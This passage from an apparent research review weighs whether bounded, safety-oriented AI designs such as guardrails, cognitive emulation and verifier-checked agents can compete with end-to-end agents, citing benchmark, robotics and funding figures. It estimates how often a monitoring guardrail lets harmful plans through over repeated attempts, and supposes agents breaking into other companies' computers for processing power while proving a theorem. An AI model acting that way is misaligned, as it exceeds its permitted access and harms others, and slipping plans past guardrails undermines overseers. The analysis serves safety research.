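Whether bounded designs can compete also depends on who pays for errors. If an error costs 100, the bounded system is worth 6.5 per job and the end-to-end system 4.5. But if the dam's owners pay only a tenth of the damage to the valley, the bounded system is worth 8.3 to them and the end-to-end system 9. They would then choose the system that is worse overall, unless the law made them pay the rest. Leahy and Alfour cite aircraft and nuclear reactors as examples of careful engineering, but governments regulate both heavily, so their safety is weak evidence that customers would demand the same care from AI companies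 without regulation.

### Judging an agent without outdoing it

A guardrail avoids much of this competition because companies can add it to the best agent available. It only has to detect dangerous plans, since the agent still has to find a good one.

Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Anyone with a calculator can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, though finding them may be extremely hard. A beginner at chess can tell whether a move is legal, but telling whether a queen sacrifice is brilliant or a blunder may require playing nearly as well as the person who made it. Predicting the harm from an unfamiliar plan is often more like judging the sacrifice, which supports Bengio's view that a guardrail should be at least as smart as the agent.

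A guardrail can wrongly block some good plans and still be useful, because the agent can propose others. If it blocks half of them, an agent with four good plans still has a 94% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the mistakes are independent. However, repeated attempts also make it more likely that a harmful plan gets through. A guardrail that misses 5% of harmful plans would let through at least one of four about 19% of the time.

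Amdahl's law applies to the guardrail as well. If the guardrail takes as long to evaluate each action as the agent takes to choose it, the system runs at half the agent's speed. A guardrail is easiest to sell when it is much smaller and cheaper to run than the agent, but a small guardrail is less likely to interpret a very capable agent's actions correctly.

### Designs that need rules

In 2023, a commenter asked Conjecture whether cognitive emulation could compete with end-to-end deep learning and, if it couldn't, whether the plan was for lawmakers to ban everything end-to-end. Leahy and Alfour partly answered this in their 2024 roadmap, where they assumed society would choose not to go straight for superintelligence. They referred readers to a separate plan, *A Narrow Path*, for the policies this would require.

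The other proposals rely on rules to different degrees.

| Design | What might persuade people to use it | What it needs from rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive emulation | Readable work that users can correct | A halt to the race for superintelligence |
| Scientist AI as a guardrail | Fewer accidents with existing agents | Limits on dangerous agents that run without one |
| LeCun's planner | Better performance in robotics and industry | Little, if it proves more capable |
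| Guaranteed safe AI | Proofs for software and critical infrastructure | A requirement that powerful AI act only through a verifier |

A halt to superintelligence would not be enough to make cognitive emulation (CoEm) competitive, because companies could still sell end-to-end systems below whatever limit governments set. The halt would mainly give CoEm developers more time and keep end-to-end systems from getting so far ahead. A ban on end-to-end systems would remove the competition, but it would also outlaw products that people already use.

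Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, had proposed in July 2026 that developers delay superintelligence until 2040. That would give the builders of bounded systems about 14 years to develop them. A sceptical commenter on Conjecture's proposal had earlier thought that regulation might slow the race a little but would not stop it, and saw a big risk that there wouldn't be time to build even an approximate form of human-like AI.

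The alignment tax matters even if governments impose rules. If a bounded system produces 95% as much as a forbidden one, a company that breaks the rule gains about 5%. If the bounded system produces only half as much, breaking the rule doubles the company's output. Suppose inspectors catch one violator in five and fine it the value of a year's lawful output. The expected fine is then 20% of that output, which is more than the company gains in a year in the first case but less than it gains in the second. Rules can protect a moderately weaker design, but they need more enforcement the further it falls behind.

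Progress on tools could also increase the temptation to build agents. *LLMs as a planning overhang* considers restricting agents while promoting language models as tools, but expects people to build agents anyway. Better forecasting and planning tools would then make those agents more powerful. The post even considers speeding up research on agents so that they arrive before the tools become so strong. That would be a drastic gamble, but the concern behind it applies to any rule that permits powerful predictors and forbids agents, since each improvement in the predictor would also improve any agent built from it.

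## Measured capability of separated and end-to-end systems

If rules get harder to enforce as a bounded design falls further behind, the size of the gap matters. Researchers have compared systems that keep a world model separate with systems that choose actions directly, first in games, then on robots, and recently on computer tasks. Most of them were trying to improve performance rather than safety, which limits what their scores can show about the safety proposals.

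### Games

MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, learns a world model of a game and searches through it for good moves. R2D2, an earlier DeepMind program, uses a network that scores each possible action directly. Over 57 Atari video games, MuZero's median score was about 2,040% of a human tester's after training on 20 billion frames of play, and R2D2's was about 1,920% after 37.5 billion.

An inspector would learn little from MuZero's world model, however. DeepMind trained it to predict only what the search needs: the rewards, the eventual result, and the moves that the search would choose. Its training gives no incentive to track anything else on the screen. In Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero still played well when its developers removed nearly all of its search, apparently because the network had learned much of the planning during training.

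In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind (2024) trained a network with 270 million weights to judge chess moves without looking ahead. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. In a tournament between programs, AlphaZero with search was still rated roughly 200 points higher than the network, a gap at which the stronger player can expect to score about three-quarters of the available game points.

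The network had also learned from a planner. Stockfish, a chess program that searches, produced the training data by evaluating about 15 billion moves from 10 million games, spending 0.05 seconds on each move. This would have taken one computer 24 years. Ruoss and colleagues had moved the planning into the training data, so the network chose moves quickly but produced no plan that anyone could read.

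Dreamer, another series of programs, uses its world model in a similar way. It learns to predict a game, then trains a policy on simulated play. During the real game, the policy picks each action without simulating the alternatives. DreamerV3 was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without learning from human players. Dreamer 4 (2025) also collected diamonds, but it learned only from recordings of people playing, with no practice in the game itself. It outperformed VPT, an OpenAI program that imitates players, with about a hundredth of the data, though it found a diamond in fewer than 1% of attempts.

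In their survey, Chu and colleagues conclude that training on experience generated by a learned world model can match or beat methods without one in Atari games, Minecraft and the control of simulated machines. The advantage is largest where real experience is scarce. This supports the view that learned world models are useful, but the safety proposals specifically need a model that stays separate from planning while the system is acting.

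### Robots

Many of today's robots run on vision-language-action models, which are end-to-end systems that take camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's movements. The main competing systems with a separate world model build on V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025 while LeCun worked there. V-JEPA 2 learns to predict an abstract summary of what a camera will see next, and a planner searches for movements whose predicted result matches a picture of the goal.

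According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, V-JEPA 2's developers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on only 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then control a robot arm even though none of those recordings came from that arm. In tests by Assran and colleagues (2025), it picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials. Octo, an open vision-language-action model, did so in 15%.

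V-JEPA 2 was slow, though, taking about 16 seconds to plan each action. At that rate, a task of 100 actions would need nearly 27 minutes of planning. A world model that generated full video of each possible future took about 4 minutes per action. Vision-language-action models typically produce several actions a second.

The largest successor is RoboJEPA, which Meta published in October 2026. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, used 6,692 hours of recorded robot actions from 12 kinds of robot. RoboJEPA is closer to the safety proposals than most systems of this type, because its world model learns only to predict and its planner is a simple search. The planner looks for the sequence of actions a that minimises

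‖ẑ(a) − z_goal‖

where ẑ(a) is the summary of the scene that the model predicts after those actions, and z_goal is the summary of the goal picture. The bars stand for the total difference between the two.

Zholus and colleagues tried RoboJEPA on a real robot arm alongside two vision-language-action models from the company Physical Intelligence. The table gives success rates.

| System | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
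|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | Picture | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |

RoboJEPA was much better at grasping and lifting, but π0.5 was about twice as good at the hardest task. Zholus and colleagues don't consider the results directly comparable, partly because a picture of the finished task gives a robot different information from a sentence. The developers of the vision-language-action models had also trained them further on DROID, a dataset of robot recordings that mostly shows objects being picked up and placed. The word "lift" is rare in DROID, which may explain a score of 0% on lifting, a task that looks easier than pick and place. Physical Intelligence has also released newer models since π0.5, so these aren't the best end-to-end systems available.

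The more useful result for the argument about competitiveness is that RoboJEPA improves predictably with computation. Its average prediction error follows

L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, E is the error that more computation can't remove, and A, α and γ are constants fitted to the data. Zholus and colleagues fitted the curve to models with up to 2 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the errors of the 4-billion and 8-billion models. With their constants for the DROID data, the error falls from about 0.29 at 10²⁰ operations to 0.26 at 10²¹, 0.23 at 10²² and 0.22 at 10²³. That is already close to the floor E, so the same method with the same data has little left to gain.

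New abilities appeared in simulation as computation grew.

| Ability | Training computation |
|---|---|
| Moving the robot's hand to a position | about 10²⁰ operations |
| Moving while holding an object | about 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Reaching around an obstacle | 10²¹ to 10²² |
| Pushing an object towards a target | about 10²² |

This pattern fits the bitter lesson, since no expert had to write down how objects behave. But overcoming the obstacle also required a change in training. Models trained to predict only 2 steps ahead didn't improve reliably with size, and small ones often beat large ones. Training them to predict 10 steps ahead fixed this and lowered the error floor. A planner needs predictions that stay accurate over a whole sequence, and training on single steps doesn't guarantee that.

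Two other successors improved on V-JEPA's planning. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) describes one of them, a world model that represents a scene as separate objects. In a simulated test of robot-arm planning, this model succeeded 86.1% of the time, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1. On placing an object, it scored 76.7% and V-JEPA 2.1 scored 0%.

*Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) describes RS-JEPA, a system that also learns what its robot can and can't reach. In 120 trials on a real arm, a V-JEPA 2 planner succeeded 24 times. RS-JEPA succeeded 26 times before practising on the robot and 64 times afterwards. In one task, a cup blocked a drawer. The V-JEPA 2 planner opened the drawer in 3 of 20 trials, while RS-JEPA learned to move the cup first and succeeded in 12.

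Nearly all of that gain came from practice, in which the system learned from the results of its own actions. Consequence-invariant training would not allow Scientist AI's Predictor to learn this way, at least within one training run. So a separate world model can perform well on a robot, but part of that performance may come from a kind of training that the Scientist AI proposal restricts.

Some developers are also recombining prediction and action. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) is about building "world-action models" on the same kind of predicted visual summaries. If such models prevail in robotics, they would bring V-JEPA's strengths to systems with no separate planner to inspect.

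### World models for computer tasks

An AI agent that uses a computer also has to predict what its actions will do. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a world model that Alibaba's Qwen team built for this. The model reads a record of what an agent has done so far and its next action, then writes what the computer would show. For example, if the agent installs a large program on a nearly full disk, the model should write an error message about lack of space.

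The Qwen team trained two versions of Qwen-AgentWorld, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, on more than 10 million records of agents at work. The records cover seven kinds of environment, including web browsers, Android phones and programming tools. The team built a benchmark from sessions of leading models, and reported that Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the computer's responses significantly better than existing frontier models did.

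The team tested two ways for the world model to help an agent.

In one design, the agent practises inside the world model, so developers can invent situations that are rare or dangerous on real computers, such as a search tool that returns only half of what the agent needs. Agents trained this way improved more than agents trained only in real environments. The world model is separate during training, but the finished agent acts without it.

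The other way is to train one model to predict the computer's responses before training it to act. This improved the agent's performance on seven benchmarks. It combines world modelling and planning rather than separating them, since the model uses the same weights to predict what actions do and to choose between them.

Neither method gives people a world model they can query before the agent acts. The Qwen team cites Richens and colleagues' theorem, described earlier, as a reason to develop world models, then uses it to justify building prediction into the agent. Supporters of end-to-end training can reasonably count that in their favour. The safety researchers who gave language agents explicit predictions at run time had less success, because the agents often failed to use them well.

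### How good end-to-end agents are now

Bounded designs would have to compete with language agents that are improving quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures these agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task they complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the metric.

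In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. A year later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months apart. The second figure was very uncertain (5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had few tasks that long. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

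At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold a year. A bounded design a year behind its rivals could do tasks only about a tenth as long, such as tasks of under three hours when its rivals could do 27-hour tasks. The alignment tax of a delay is therefore much larger than in a slower industry, though it would shrink if progress slowed.

These figures come mostly from software tasks with answers that a computer can check, the kind of task that reinforcement learning suits best. METR also gave models work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

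METR's headline time horizons are also set at a 50% success rate. METR doesn't give a figure for 99% success. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that estimating one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Conjecture's commercial argument was about this kind of reliability, so the headline figures are weak evidence of whether buyers would pay for it.

Results from the companies' own work are similar. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

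OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Even at a company trying to automate research, researchers still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, though they no longer approve each step.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Human graders gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65% against that standard, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The two models score about the same on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks, so models with similar benchmark scores can differ greatly in how well they do useful work.

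Language agents have also become good at games they have never seen. ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent in small interactive environments without instructions, so it has to discover the rules by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a scaffold adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). With the standard scaffold, Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

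To do well at this test, an agent has to learn how an environment behaves, so these models must be doing some world modelling. They do it inside a general-purpose network, without a separate component. Astra's 30-point gain from a better scaffold is more encouraging for bounded designs, because it shows that ordinary code around a model can still greatly improve the whole system's performance.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

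AI systems have already performed at the highest level under one kind of bound. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow could "blow up" and reach infinite speed. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents proved in 88 hours that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A computer checked the proof. A mathematician disputes how much credit OpenAI deserves, but that doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

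Dalrymple and colleagues proposed this division of labour for guaranteed safe AI. The agents worked for a combined 880,000 hours, or about 100 years, and nobody had to understand or trust what they were doing. The strict check didn't make the agents less capable. If anything, it made their work more valuable, since a long AI-written proof that nobody could check would have convinced few mathematicians.

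It worked because mathematicians, unlike the dam's engineers, can state exactly what counts as a solution. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the problem they meant, but that statement is far shorter than the proof.

The check also applies only to the finished proof, so it would have accepted the same proof from agents that had broken into another company's computers during the 88 hours to get more processing power. The proof would still be valid, but a safety case for the agents would need a separate limit on what they could do while they searched.

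### Funding and computation

Neither Conjecture's cognitive emulation nor LawZero's Scientist AI appears to have been tested on a task where it could be compared with an end-to-end system.

Their budgets are part of the reason. Conjecture raised roughly $10 million in 2022. Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* that LawZero started in June 2025 with US$30 million and had passed US$35 million by that August. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would together provide up to C$300 million. Riehl (2026) reported in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that LawZero would use the money to open an office in Berlin, hire researchers and set up dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada.

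The C$300 million committed to LawZero is a little over US$200 million. That is a lot for a safety project, and several times what LawZero had before, but it is small compared with what the leading companies spend. In OpenAI's November figures, its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the highest use at $23,000 a day. At the median rate, 1,000 researchers would use up LawZero's C$300 million in about 90 days, excluding salaries and model training.

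Separated systems in robotics have also been trained with far less computation than language models. The largest RoboJEPA training run used 9.5 × 10²² operations. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, roughly 200 times as many, and language models have grown since then.

Nobody has tried to build a Scientist AI with a budget like that of an end-to-end system, so the absence of a competitive one isn't evidence that the design can't compete. But more money wouldn't necessarily let it catch up, because RoboJEPA's prediction error shows how returns can fall when developers add computation without changing the method or the data.

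### Why the scores don't measure the alignment tax

MuZero, Dreamer and Qwen-AgentWorld use world models to make their agents perform better, and their parts were shaped to work well together. MuZero's model learns to support its search, and Dreamer's policy learns from rewards inside its model. If a change to the world model raises the agent's score but makes the agent harder to understand, this kind of training favours the change.

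The safety proposals would impose conditions that none of the systems above had to meet, such as contextualized data, steps that people can follow or a world model that supports proofs. These conditions are likely to account for much of the alignment tax.

Even RoboJEPA, whose world model learned only to predict, lacks most of the safeguards of a bounded design. Its objective is a single distance between two lists of numbers. It has nothing like LeCun's guardrail costs, so the planner would treat a path through a person's hand the same as any other path that led to the goal. Its world model is also unreadable, so a person would have to train another network to find out whether it represented the hand. RoboJEPA's scores show what a separate planner can do on a robot, but not how much worse it would do with a reliable rule against hitting people.

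The scores could mislead readers about the effect of separating world modelling from planning. A separated system may win because it had better data, as RoboJEPA may have for grasping, or lose because its developers had a two-hundredth of the computation.

A fair measurement would start with one dataset and one computing budget. Developers would train an end-to-end agent and a bounded one, give both the same tasks, and record how often each succeeded, what it cost to run, and how often it did harm. They could then add the safety conditions one at a time to find out how much each reduced the success rate or raised the running cost. They could start with little compute by following Bengio and colleagues' suggestion to train an ordinary language model further on contextualized data, as long as they also trained a copy on the same text without the labels.

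The closest existing measurements are of smaller changes. Bu and colleagues measured the accuracy their models lost through strict hand-offs, and Zhao and colleagues measured the extra tokens their agents used under compulsory checks. Both studies added particular safety measures to models that were already good at the work. Nobody has yet measured how much capability or efficiency is lost by building a whole system to be bounded from the start.
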